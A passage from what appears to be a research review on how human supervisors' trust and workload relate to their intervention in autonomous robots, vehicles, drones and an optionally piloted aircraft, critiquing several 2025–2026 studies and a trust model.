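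The model also has an equation that converts trust into the ring radius the supervisor chooses, but Williams and colleagues report prediction errors only for trust. Even an accurate prediction of the radius would not show how often people intervene. A supervisor who distrusts the robots might narrow the ring to find more survivors or widen it to cover more ground, so the radius does not measure distrust as frequent replanning might.

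In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026) studied people who monitored autonomous ground and air vehicles for hazards. Participants rated their awareness higher when vibration or other touch signals supplemented or replaced a visual display, and their workload did not increase. *A Systems Engineering Framework for Vision-Language-Enabled UAV Triage and Disaster Response* (2026) reports that AI help lowered ratings of mental demand, effort and frustration in a simulated drone-assisted triage task. Participants also gave the AI high trust ratings, but only in the condition with AI help, and these ratings do not show whether trust affected what they did.

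*Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft* (2025) connects trust, workload and intervention, though only in an illustrative account of tests on a single aircraft. In this account, test pilots take over when their trust falls below a threshold. The threshold rises during the takeoff run as risk and workload increase, and also when a pilot grows impatient with the aircraft's gentle driving on the ground. A pilot can therefore take over without having lost any trust. The researchers inferred the pilots' trust afterward from tests designed for other purposes, so their trust curves are a hypothesis. The curves still suggest that workload affects intervention directly, a link the CHAS model lacks. The direction of this effect may depend on the situation, because the pilots seem readier to take over when they are busy, whereas some of Clare's operators said they relied on the scheduler more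 when busy.
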